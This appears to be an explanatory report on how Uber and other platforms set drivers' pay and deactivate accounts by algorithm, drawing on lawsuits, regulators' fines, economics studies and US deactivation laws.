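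WIE International bases its case against Uber on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the foundation argues that Uber breaks this rule when setting pay and allocating trips. It also alleges that Uber had no lawful basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, told drivers too little about this, and sent their data to the United States without proper safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants the court to order Uber to stop these practices, destroy the data behind its pay models, and pay compensation. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

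The summary describes "profiling" and permanent surveillance, and says drivers can't tell how Uber's conclusions about them affect their pay. It does not allege that Uber offered two drivers different amounts for the same trip, and WIE International could win its Article 22 claim without proving this. Even a formula that used only distance and the time of day could produce automated decisions with serious effects on a driver's income. The foundation must show that no person plays a meaningful part in the decisions, and defeat any argument that one of the law's exceptions applies. A 2023 ruling helps its case, because Dutch judges treated Uber's price calculation and trip assignment as automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*.

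Compensation for lost pay will be harder to win. WIE International's *Participation Agreement* defines the loss as the difference between what drivers earned and what they would have earned without dynamic pay. Nobody could observe the second amount, so the foundation commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate it from the records of British and Dutch drivers. Oxera found that 66.7% of the British drivers in its data had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and that 48% of the Dutch drivers had lost an average of €7,508. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) gives affected drivers' hourly losses, adjusted for inflation, as £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

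These averages leave out the third of British drivers and just over half of Dutch drivers in the groups who did not lose earnings. An average of only the drivers who lost earnings would show a loss even if drivers as a whole earned the same as before, so multiplying it by the number of Uber drivers would not give their total loss. The foundation also has to separate the effect of Uber's pay system from everything else that changed after 2020, including demand during the pandemic and the number of drivers on the road. Binns and colleagues could not do this for the 2023 change.

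"Dynamic pay" has a broader meaning in the lawsuit than in the Oxford audit. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* traces it to upfront pricing in 2020, whereas the Oxford comparison begins when Uber made its commission variable in Britain, so the two estimates of losses measure different things. An outside funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the case and can receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation if the case succeeds.

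### Laws on pay set from personal data

In the United States, personalised pay is generally considered legal as long as it doesn't break minimum-wage or anti-discrimination laws, Dubal wrote. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks courts could eventually treat it as an unfair trade practice, but Fordham Law News reports that she knew of no such case. Dubal argues that making drivers employees would give them a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to form a union, but that Uber and Lyft could still personalise any pay above a low minimum wage.

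Some legislators have proposed banning the practice. In July 2025, US Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, which would prohibit companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices or wages. Colorado legislators considered a bill with a similar aim, HB25-1264, the same year.

A ban on using personal data would still allow pay to vary with time and place. It might also allow a company to test different formulas on randomly chosen drivers, or to start every offer low and raise it until somebody accepts. Bonuses are harder to deal with. According to Equitable Growth, Dubal asks whether a ban should cover all digital bonuses or permit those that a company offers consistently to all workers. If the law permitted consistent bonuses, Uber could still pay Domingo $100 for 96 trips, but it would have to make his friends the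 same offer.

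## What studies of the platforms' internal data find

Uber records every login and trip, so it can find out what its drivers earn without relying on volunteers or screenshots. During the 2010s it let a few economists work with those records. Four of the resulting papers cover the value of flexible hours, the effect of fare changes, the pay gap between men and women, and surge pricing.

All four studies describe an older Uber that paid drivers by rate card, multiplied by any surge, and typically took a commission of 20% to 30%. Their data end years before upfront pay spread among American drivers. Uber staff were also closely involved. Jonathan Hall, an economist at the company, co-wrote two of the papers, and the other two acknowledge his help.

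### What a free choice of hours is worth

In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate the dollar value of drivers' freedom to choose when they work. Their data covered every hour that American drivers worked on UberX, Uber's standard service, between September 2015 and April 2016. Their main estimates use data on 197,517 drivers in 20 large cities who worked in at least 16 of the 36 weeks.

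The method relies on the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a person will work in a particular hour. If a driver works on Tuesday evening for an expected $15 an hour but stays home on Friday evening, when she could expect $25, her time must be worth more to her on Friday. From millions of such decisions, the researchers estimated how each driver's reservation wage varied over the week and how much it changed unpredictably, for instance because a child fell ill. For the median driver, the unpredictable hourly changes had a standard deviation of about $13, which is large compared with what an hour's driving paid.

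A driver who would have worked for $12 and earns $20 gains a surplus of $8. Chen and colleagues found that these gains added up to about 40% of drivers' pay, or roughly $150 a week. They then calculated how the same drivers would respond if they had less choice over their hours but the same hourly pay. If drivers had to work eight-hour shifts, like many taxi drivers, they would cut their hours from about 15 a week to fewer than five. Drivers most valued being able to change their plans at short notice. If they had to commit to a schedule a month ahead, most would gain almost nothing from the job, even if they had picked the schedule themselves.

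Even without a model, the raw records support much of this and show that many drivers use the freedom they praise in surveys. Drivers worked 12 hours or less in about half of all weeks and more than 40 hours in only 9%. A driver who worked a given three-hour block one week had a 47% chance of working it the next.

The dollar value is less certain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers had already chosen flexible work, so they probably value it more than other people do. Uber's records also can't show what drivers do after logging off, so a driver who spent Friday evening driving for Lyft would look like someone who preferred to stay at home.

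The study also compares hours drivers choose with fixed hours only at Uber's existing pay rates. A job with fixed shifts might pay for waiting time and sick leave, and a law that made drivers employees wouldn't necessarily fix their shifts. The Heritage Foundation's *The Value of Flexible Work Is Higher Than You May Think* uses the 40% figure to argue against regulating gig work, but both points weaken that argument.

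One of the four researchers worked for Uber, and Chen, a former employee, still held stock options. The other two had no material financial ties to the company. Uber could review the paper to check that it didn't present confidential information misleadingly, but couldn't dispute the findings. The paper acknowledges the drawback of letting people drive whenever they like, which is that nobody limits the number of drivers to keep pay up, so pay in any hour depends on how little the last driver to log in will accept.

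### Why a fare rise wears off

The same free entry explains why raising fares did so little for drivers' hourly earnings. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) followed 36 American cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its basic rates several times in each city. The study compared cities where fares had just changed with cities where they hadn't, allowing for each city's own trend.

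In the first week after a 10% fare rise, drivers' hourly earnings went up by about 6%. By the eighth week, the gain had shrunk to about 1%. The estimated long-run gain is 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

In this example of where the money went, the starting figures are invented, but the percentage changes match the study's estimates. Hall and colleagues define utilisation more narrowly than usual, as the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger in the car, excluding the drive to the pickup.

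| Stage | Hours logged in | Hours with passengers | Utilisation | Pay per passenger hour | Pay per logged-in hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | $30.00 | $18.00 |
| Fares go up 10% and nobody has reacted | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | $33.00 | $19.80 |
| Riders travel 2.5% less and average surge falls 2% | 1,000 | 585 | 58.5% | $32.34 | $18.92 |
| Drivers log in for about 5% more hours | 1,048 | 585 | 55.8% | $32.34 | $18.05 |

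These reactions overlap. Driving becomes more attractive, so existing drivers work longer and others start driving. They compete for slightly fewer trips, and each spends more of the hour waiting. Drivers as a group take home about 5% more money but also work about 5% more hours. Riders pay more and get a car about 6% sooner, because more free cars are nearby.

A fare cut has the opposite effects. This helps with the old argument over Uber's claim that lower fares raised hourly earnings by 25%, which forum members call "Uber math". In these cities, hourly earnings fell after a cut and then recovered to about their old level, with neither a 25% rise nor a lasting collapse. But drivers had to work harder for the same money. After a 10% cut, a driver who used to carry passengers for 36 minutes of each hour would carry them for about 38 and a half. Busier hours also cost more in fuel and wear,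 because drivers go about 30% more slowly, or stop altogether, when they have no passenger. Drivers responded to cuts by working less, and Hall and colleagues conclude that drivers were better off with higher fares.

Uber chose which cities got new fares, which could bias the comparison. If it cut fares where business was already about to pick up, earnings would have recovered anyway. The researchers found no sign of unusual trends in the 15 weeks before a change, and the results held up when they allowed for local unemployment and Uber's market share. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and Horton's wife had been both. Their contract gave nobody the right to review the manuscript beforehand.

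Hall and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold wherever drivers are paid per trip. That seems right for a general rise in drivers' pay, which would still attract more drivers. But in their data, higher fares also meant higher pay for drivers. Uber can now charge riders more without offering drivers more. When it does, riders take fewer trips, and drivers wait longer without earning more per trip. In the British drivers' pooled records, waits grew while pay for time on jobs fell slightly, which looks more like this situation than like the fare rises of 2014 to 2017.

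### Unequal pay from a formula that ignores sex

*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) used records of more than a million American Uber drivers. Men earned about 7% more per hour than women, even though the pay formula did not depend on sex. In a 2018 version, Cook and colleagues stressed that they knew the formula exactly, so they could work out where the whole gap came from.

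Experience explained a third of the gap between men's and women's earnings, because drivers earn more as they learn the job and the average man had been driving for Uber longer. Men also drove 2.2% faster, which Cook and colleagues say explains half the gap. The rest came from men driving in places with more surge pricing and shorter waits.

The figure for speed is a little puzzling, because half the gap is about 3.5%, but a driver who covers 2.2% more ground would normally earn at most about 2.2% more. Faster drivers may differ in other ways that the analysis counts as speed. Either way, paying for distance rewards drivers who complete trips quickly, which a platform that wanted safer driving might prefer not to do.

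How fair the gap seems depends partly on why women drive where and when they do. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, summarises the last part of the gap as the result of "choices made over where to drive", while the paper's abstract refers to both preferences and constraints. The difference matters for Zara, the British driver who avoids nights because she feels unsafe. Uber's records show that she logged off before the surge began, but they don't include her reason for doing so.

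The study rules out a formula that directly pays women less, at least for those years. It can't rule this out for upfront pay, which uses many more factors. A formula without information about sex could still lower women's pay by using behaviour that differs between men and women, such as which trips they refuse.

### Who gains from surge

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates who would gain and lose if Uber charged the same rates at all times. It uses about half a million trips in central Houston over three and a half weeks in March and April 2017. Lyft had left the city in a dispute over background checks, so Castillo didn't have to guess what a rival's riders and drivers were doing.

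Because Uber used surge throughout, Castillo had to simulate Houston without it, which required knowing how people respond to prices. He could estimate this because Uber rounds its surge multiplier. If the algorithm calculates 1.24 in one place and 1.26 in another, and rounds them to 1.2 and 1.3, riders in nearly identical conditions see different fares. Comparing these riders shows how many give up when the price rises. He estimated drivers' movements in a similar way and used experiments to estimate slower responses, such as how often people open the app.

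As a share of gross revenue, surge pricing made riders better off by 3.57%, made drivers worse off by 0.98% and reduced Uber's current profits by 0.50%. On a $12 trip, which is about the average that an earlier draft implies, riders gain 43 cents, drivers lose 12 cents and Uber loses 6 cents. Riders at every income level gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

In the earlier draft, Castillo (2020) explains why drivers lose from surge pricing even though it pays them extra. Uber can keep its ordinary fares low because surge lets it raise them whenever cars run short. With flat fares, it would have to charge more all day to avoid shortages. Drivers who work at busy times gain from surge, while those who also drive through quiet afternoons mostly get the low fares. On this account, Uber accepts a small loss because satisfied riders come back.

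The result depends on what Uber would charge without surge, which nobody has observed. The draft assumes that Uber would choose the flat price that suits riders best. The estimates also changed considerably between versions. In the draft, drivers lost 1.81% of revenue, nearly twice the published figure. The same groups gain and lose in both versions, and that finding is more reliable than the exact sizes. Castillo, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, thanks several Uber employees for making the project possible, yet he writes that drivers "might have good reason to complain", since they earned little more than the minimum wage.

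In 2017, a surge multiplier raised the rider's fare and the driver's pay in the same proportion. In the more recent Colorado trip records, Uber kept over half of the extra money from surge, so the split may now be quite different.

### The platforms' case

These studies support a serious defence of central matching and variable prices. If an average ride lasts 15 minutes and the nearest free car is 5 minutes away, a busy driver can complete three trips an hour. When demand is so high that the nearest free car is 15 minutes away, the same driver completes only two and spends half the hour driving to pickups. Without surge pricing, drivers therefore carry the fewest people when the most people want rides. Raising the price keeps some cars free, which shortens pickups.

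Hall and colleagues also argue for letting the platform set fares, because a rider who needs a car now can't easily compare offers from a dozen drivers at different distances. If drivers named their own prices, they might all charge more and sit idle longer. Uber can also line up a driver's next trip before the current one ends, which no driver could arrange alone. Drivers get these benefits while choosing their own hours, which Chen and colleagues found they value highly.

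Even with surge pricing and central matching, drivers in Houston had a passenger in the car for only 46% of their logged-in time. They spent 21% driving to pickups and 33% waiting. Drivers are not paid for waiting, although some of it keeps pickups short for riders.

### What an opposing witness found in the records

Massachusetts sued Uber and Lyft, arguing that their drivers were employees under state law. The state attorney general's office gathered evidence for several years through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. David Weil, an economist at Brandeis University who once ran the US Labor Department's labour standards agency, was the state's lead expert witness. In that role he had access to the evidence and saw internal records that the companies hadn't chosen to share.

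Weil (2026) argues in a July article in The American Prospect that drivers have flexible hours because flexibility is "the essential core of Uber's and Lyft's business model", not because drivers want it. Around the time the companies went public, he writes, both began setting riders' prices and drivers' pay separately to control the margin on every ride. They need many drivers when a concert ends and few an hour later. Because they don't pay drivers for waiting, attracting too many costs them nothing, so they have no reason to impose shifts.

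Weil says he has revealed only what he said in public testimony, so his article contains no internal documents or tables for readers to check. But his view of how the market works mostly matches that of the economists who had Uber's permission. Like him, Chen and colleagues say that free entry can push pay down, and Hall and colleagues find that extra drivers shorten riders' waits but leave drivers busy less of the time. His account is also consistent with the finding that drivers value flexibility, since an arrangement can suit both the platform and its drivers.

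Weil goes further, writing that the companies "calculate each driver's momentary willingness to work". If the court record showed this, it would be the best evidence yet of personalised pay. But he also describes the aim as paying the minimum needed to attract enough drivers, which a company could do by offering every nearby driver the same pay. The article doesn't make clear whether he saw evidence in the court record of pay set for each driver or only of pay set for an area.

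Weil disagrees with Uber and Lyft mainly over what would happen if drivers became employees. The companies have long said that flexible hours depend on contractor status, which Weil calls a bluff. No law stops an employer from offering flexible hours, and he points out that the companies kept the same model in New York City, where they must pay for all of drivers' time.

New York is a weaker example than Weil suggests. A post on the labour law blog OnLabor describes how Lyft responded to the city's wage floor by restricting drivers' access to the app when demand was low. Weil's own reasoning would predict this, because idle drivers cost a company money once it has to pay them for waiting. Another OnLabor post argues that platforms let drivers choose their hours partly to avoid looking like employers, so platforms would have less reason to do this if courts treated them as employers anyway.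 Employee status probably wouldn't bring back fixed shifts, but it might lead platforms to restrict access to the app when demand is low.

The companies settled in June 2024 for $175 million, so no court decided who was right. The deal let them keep treating drivers as contractors but gave drivers new benefits, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. In a public letter that Weil quotes, Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, called for a framework that protects independent workers "while preserving the flexibility they want". An opinion article in CommonWealth Beacon says that the companies' lawyers dropped the flexibility argument during the trial and instead argued that the companies, like Airbnb, are technology firms that connect two sides of a market. Weil replies that Airbnb's hosts set their own prices. The comparison is also harder to defend because Uber's economists had described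 a platform that sets the price.

Neither company appears to have responded directly to Weil's article. When Massachusetts drivers won recognition for their union about six weeks before the article came out, Uber promised to work with the union while preserving "driver flexibility and hard-won benefits" (Political Bytes, 2026).

### Which questions get asked

Economists who used Uber's data with its permission still published results unwelcome to the company. They reported that surge pricing hurts drivers, that fare cuts leave drivers worse off, and that female drivers earn less than male drivers.

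Permission probably has more influence on which subjects researchers study. Uber's records could show whether drivers who refuse low-paying trips get better or worse offers afterwards, how often the company reverses a deactivation, and whether two drivers would be paid different amounts for the same job. None of the four papers examines these questions. Outsiders can't tell whether Uber rejected such projects, economists never proposed them, or someone inside the company did the work but it was never published. Economists also have reason to prefer labour supply and pricing, which are established subjects in their field.

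The work is also hard to check. Castillo couldn't publish all of his data, so other researchers get his code with an artificial dataset that isn't designed to reproduce his results. The journal tested a simplified version of the code. Anyone repeating the study with current pay rules would have to ask Uber for the data.

A lawsuit can give researchers access to internal data without the company's permission, but it also limits their questions to those relevant to the case. The Massachusetts case was about whether drivers were employees, and Weil's task was to explain how the companies make money. Most of what he read remains confidential.

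*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, describes research on who gains when a platform tailors prices to individual riders. The research uses internal records of 1.9 million ride requests from Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Liftago's drivers bid for each trip by naming their own price, so the records contain no pay offers set by an algorithm.

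## Court rulings and official records on dispatch and deactivation

Most of what outsiders know about how platforms block and reinstate drivers comes from judges and regulators, who can demand an explanation and penalise a company that refuses. These explanations are unusually detailed, but companies write them to defend themselves, and a lawsuit may involve only a few drivers.

### How a driver loses access

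A deactivation usually begins with a flag on the account, for example for a customer's complaint, an expired document or suspected fraud. Software can detect many of these problems automatically. In Europe, Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to have taken detours to inflate fares, or to have accepted trips they didn't mean to complete, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Such systems can also flag honest drivers, for example when they take a detour around a closed road.

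Gregory Hardin, an American driver, said in Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) that Uber flagged his account after he logged in from a new iPhone, and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. A new device can be a sign that somebody else is using an account, so Uber had some reason to flag it. But Hardin says he sent a long appeal and repeated emails, and Uber did not change its decision.

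The New York Taxi Workers Alliance told Wishnia (*NYC Taxi Union Calls for Law to Stop Unfair Firings*) that drivers often find out they have been blocked only when they try to log in.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court in 2021 that its software only detects possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigates, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team must agree before Uber deactivates an account, according to the law firm De Clercq.

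After that, the driver can appeal to the company. Drivers told the Economic Hardship Reporting Project that they have to appeal through an app, which is hard for people whose first language isn't English. Lyft says it phones the driver during an investigation and sends an email if nobody answers. Uber says people review every appeal.

In New York, Uber has also run an appeal panel since 2016, set up with input from the Independent Drivers Guild, whose president calls it a lifeline for thousands of drivers a year. But Uber decides who may use the panel and excludes anyone accused of anything related to "safety", according to Documented's *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* (2025). So a driver can't use it if a passenger falsely accuses them of dangerous driving.

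Companies' statements about human involvement refer to different steps. Uber can truthfully say that people review every appeal even if software blocked the account. If software blocks a driver on Monday and a person clears them on Friday, the driver has had a human review but has lost most of a week's pay.

### What the Dutch courts decided

Drivers from Britain and Portugal, with help from Worker Info Exchange, have sued Uber in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters. They relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions, and Article 15, which gives people a right to their data and to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

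In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account of its fraud team and rejected the drivers' claim. The judge concluded that people were involved because two employees made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*. A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers within a week on the grounds that an algorithm had dismissed them, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. The second ruling was a default judgment, meaning that Uber had not defended the case, so it does not show that the court changed its mind and is poor evidence of how Uber's reviews worked.

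The district court was harder on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court ordered Ola to tell drivers the "main assessment criteria" behind its automated decisions and the role those criteria played, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023. One involved four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. In the other two, six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers sought their data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court treated several kinds of decision as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts.

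The Uber drivers had asked about batched matching, the system that pools requests before pairing them with drivers. Uber had sent them only a general description of their data, as a PDF. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court gave Uber a month to provide the data in a commonly used electronic form, complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The Ola drivers had asked how Ola allocates trips, and about a fraud score and an "earning profile" that it kept on them. The rulings recognised a right to information about the logic behind matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, according to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a summary from IViR at the University of Amsterdam.

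This right covers only a driver's own data. A driver might learn that ratings affect which trips he gets, and what his rating was on a given night, but he couldn't tell whether the app had offered a better trip to another driver parked nearby.

The appeal judges disagreed with the district court on deactivation. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the judges found that Uber hadn't shown this to be much more than a symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's summary of the case. Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind its decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets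 to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision.

The judges ruled on what Uber had proved, so reviewers in Kraków may still have read every file carefully. But Uber held all the records and had a strong reason to produce any that helped its case. Its failure to do so is decent evidence that the reviews of these four drivers were cursory. It is much weaker evidence about Uber's reviews in general, or about how the company handles such cases today.

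Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties over two of the drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The €584,000 equals 146 days at that rate. The App Drivers & Couriers Union, which supported the case, says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information for its own commercial benefit (ADCU). The rulings have since been useful to others, including the foundation that sued Uber over dynamic pay in Amsterdam in 2026, but an explanation that Uber gives to one driver isn't automatically shared with anyone else.

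### Data protection fines

Regulators can examine a whole system rather than a few drivers' cases. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed for more than 170 drivers. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software, with no human involved, blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

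Uber is appealing. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The Dutch authority contradicts the second claim, saying that Uber automated some permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber's earlier account of its two-person fraud reviews could still be right, because it concerned only fraud.

The number of drivers affected is also unclear, because the authority has not published a count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But the decision covers 2018 to 2022 and also includes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which were probably far more common. The article also says that Uber has since stopped the conduct, so the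 fine is evidence of how Uber used to remove drivers.

The same French complaint led to two earlier fines against Uber. The €10 million fine in 2023 concerned what Uber told drivers about their data, and the €290 million fine in 2024 concerned its transfers of data outside the EU, so neither provides much evidence about dispatch or deactivation.

Delivery companies have faced smaller penalties. Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in 2021 over its handling of riders' data. Privacy International and 11 other organisations cited that fine in *Time to deliver answers*, a January 2025 letter to Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber. They also accused the industry of using automated systems to deactivate couriers over minor overpayments, and asked the companies to let workers and public interest groups test their algorithms.

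In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders who missed work by cutting their access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Deliveroo didn't need to single out strikers to penalise them, because a rule that ignores the reason for an absence affects strikers too.

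### New York's lockouts

New York City has more access to dispatch data than almost any other place, because Uber and Lyft must send it records of drivers' hours and trips. But companies can change what such records show by changing which drivers can log in, as Uber and Lyft did in 2024.

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission has set minimum pay for app drivers since 2019. The companies pay by the mile and minute only while a driver is on a trip, so the commission raises those rates to make up for waiting time. It bases the increase on the utilisation rate, defined as the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers. The lower the utilisation rate, the more companies must pay per trip. The commission used to calculate each year's utilisation rate from the companies' data and use it to set the following year's pay, according to the New York City Comptroller.

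Drivers have said since the pay minimum began that Uber and Lyft lock them out of the apps to get around it, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). In 2024 the companies locked out many drivers, sometimes for hours and sometimes just after a trip. Unlike other deactivations, these lockouts aren't caused by anything the driver did. A locked-out driver who waits in her car isn't logged in, so her waiting time isn't counted in the data.

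The table shows how this could lower pay in a hypothetical case where the city wants drivers to earn $20 for each logged-in hour and every driver loses one idle hour a day to a lockout. It leaves out vehicle costs, which the real formula includes.

| | No lockout | One hour locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the driver is out working | 10 | 10 |
| Hours logged in | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with passengers | 5.3 | 5.3 |
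| Measured utilisation | 53% | 59% |
| Minimum pay per passenger hour | $37.74 | $33.96 |
| Pay for the day at that rate | $200 | $180 |

The city's formula would now give the driver 10% less for the same ten hours in her car and the same passengers.

The commission's chair, David Do, testified in March 2025 that the lockouts were mainly meant to inflate the utilisation rate and avoid paying drivers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). The companies said the city's rules, including a required average utilisation of 53%, had made the lockouts necessary, and Lyft called the pay formula "broken", City Limits reported. Both sides therefore agree that the companies were responding to the formula, which makes idle drivers expensive whether or not a company also hopes to lower next year's rates.

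The official data weren't much help to outsiders at the time. The city's comptroller, who audits its agencies, had to write to the commission in September 2024 to request figures on utilisation and lockouts (New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024)). Much of the public evidence came from drivers. Bloomberg collected over 5,300 screenshots and interviewed about 120 drivers, according to a blog post by aritang, *Once upon a time…*. Bloomberg found lockouts at nearly every hour of the day, including at busy times and in surge zones, where a shortage of passengers can't have been the reason. Because the screenshots came from volunteers, they can't show how many hours the average driver lost, but they can show when and where lockouts occurred, which the utilisation rate doesn't show.

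Uber suspended its lockouts in September 2024 under a deal with the city, and in June 2025 the commission changed its rules. The new rules require companies to give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access, and are also meant to prevent lockouts in the middle of a shift. They took effect on 1 August 2025 and raised minimum pay by 5%, to $29.07 for a trip of 30 minutes and 7.5 miles, according to amNewYork. The commission also changed how it calculates utilisation and began collecting more data on drivers' availability (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, *Notice of Promulgation*, 2025).

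Perhaps the most important change is that a new utilisation figure no longer alters pay automatically. The commission wants to consider other causes of a change in the figure first, such as lockouts and waitlists for new drivers. Uber told Transport Topics (*NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*) that it did not expect more lockouts, but it had already stopped taking on new drivers. A waitlist also keeps utilisation up, but is harder to detect in trip data because the people on it have never logged in.

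### American laws on deactivation

Several American states and cities now require platforms to explain deactivations or hear appeals. These laws also create records that researchers could use.

| Place | Who is covered | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington state | Ride-hailing drivers | Notice, appeal to a panel with a neutral member, back pay | Applies to deactivations since January 2023 |
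| Seattle | Delivery and other app-based workers | Notice, access to the records behind the decision, internal appeal | In force since January 2025, with limited enforcement until June 2027 |
| Colorado | Ride-hailing drivers | Published procedures, appeals, regular reports on deactivations | In force since February 2025 |
| New York City | Ride-hailing drivers | Just cause or an economic reason, and usually advance notice | Blocked in July 2026 |
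| Illinois | Ride-hailing drivers | A path to an appeals process and union representation | Signed in August 2026 |

Under its deactivation law, Seattle can already check whether a company followed procedures such as giving notice (Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*). From 1 June 2027 it will also be able to judge whether the deactivation was fair. The company will have to show that the worker more likely than not broke its policy, that its investigation was objective, and that the penalty was proportionate (Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*). Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued to stop the law on free-speech grounds, but a divided federal appeals court ruled against them on 4 March 2026 (The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle's App-Based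 Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*).

The companies were more successful in New York City, where Uber and Lyft had blocked Local Law 52 by 23 July 2026, five days before it was due to take effect (Stephens, *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections*, 2026). The law would have required companies to have a good reason and give advance notice before removing drivers, but allowed immediate removal for fraud, account sharing or serious misconduct such as violence. Uber sued in June, arguing that the law endangered the public and violated the company's rights to free speech and due process (Insurance Journal, *Uber Sues New York City Over 'Reckless' Driver Protection Law*, 2026).

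The block may also have deprived researchers of a valuable source. In July, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) had proposed detailed rules on the records companies would keep and the reports they would file under the law. In one example of what an agency can find out about delivery apps, the same department reported that DoorDash and Uber had designed their interfaces in ways that cost couriers $550 million in tips, according to City of New York's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026).

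### How many drivers get back on the app

The two best figures on reinstatement differ widely. In Washington state, 80% of deactivated drivers who qualified for representation between July 2021 and December 2023 had the decision overturned, according to *FareShare*. In Chicago, platforms had reinstated about 3.5% of the more than 30,000 drivers they deactivated between January 2019 and 20 July 2026, according to city data that the news outlet Capital & Main obtained.

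Most of this gap could arise because the two figures cover different groups. The Washington figure covers only drivers who sought help from the drivers' union and qualified for it. The Chicago figure covers everyone who lost access, including drivers who never appealed and drivers the platform had good reason to remove. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 50 of them get a representative, and 40 of those win. Those 40 are 80% of the represented drivers but only 4% of all deactivated drivers.

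The figures therefore don't show that 96.5% of Chicago's deactivations were justified or that 80% of Washington's were wrong. In Washington, drivers with weak cases may never have contacted the union. Most cases there also end in a negotiated settlement, and a company might let a driver back simply because a hearing would cost more. *FareShare* obscures these limits in its introduction by describing the 80% as the share of deactivations that platforms overturn on appeal.

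Even so, a large majority of the represented drivers in Washington got their accounts back once an outside representative could ask the company for its reasons and present the driver's side. This suggests that the companies' own reviews were not careful, because a careful review would seldom have left a representative much to add.

Washington's process has more steps than an appeal inside the app. The platform must give a deactivated driver contact details for Drivers Union, which runs the state's certified support centre. A representative, often one who speaks the driver's language, interviews the driver for up to an hour and collects messages and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it deactivated the account and try to settle. If that fails, a panel that includes a neutral third party can make a binding decision and award back pay.

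By the time of the study, the union had helped over 1,400 drivers get back on the apps and recovered about $3.5 million. Some drivers got their accounts back without any money, and others took money instead of reinstatement.

Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues built the FareShare tool to calculate pay lost to deactivation. Lost pay is the driver's average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before deactivation, multiplied by the days without access, plus 12% interest. A driver who earned $12,600 in those 84 days averaged $150 a day, and could claim $6,000 before interest for 40 days without access. If the company neither supplies earnings records nor accepts the driver's own, the rules use a fixed $200 a day, which would raise the same claim to $8,000. Companies therefore have a reason to produce records for drivers who averaged less than $200 a day.

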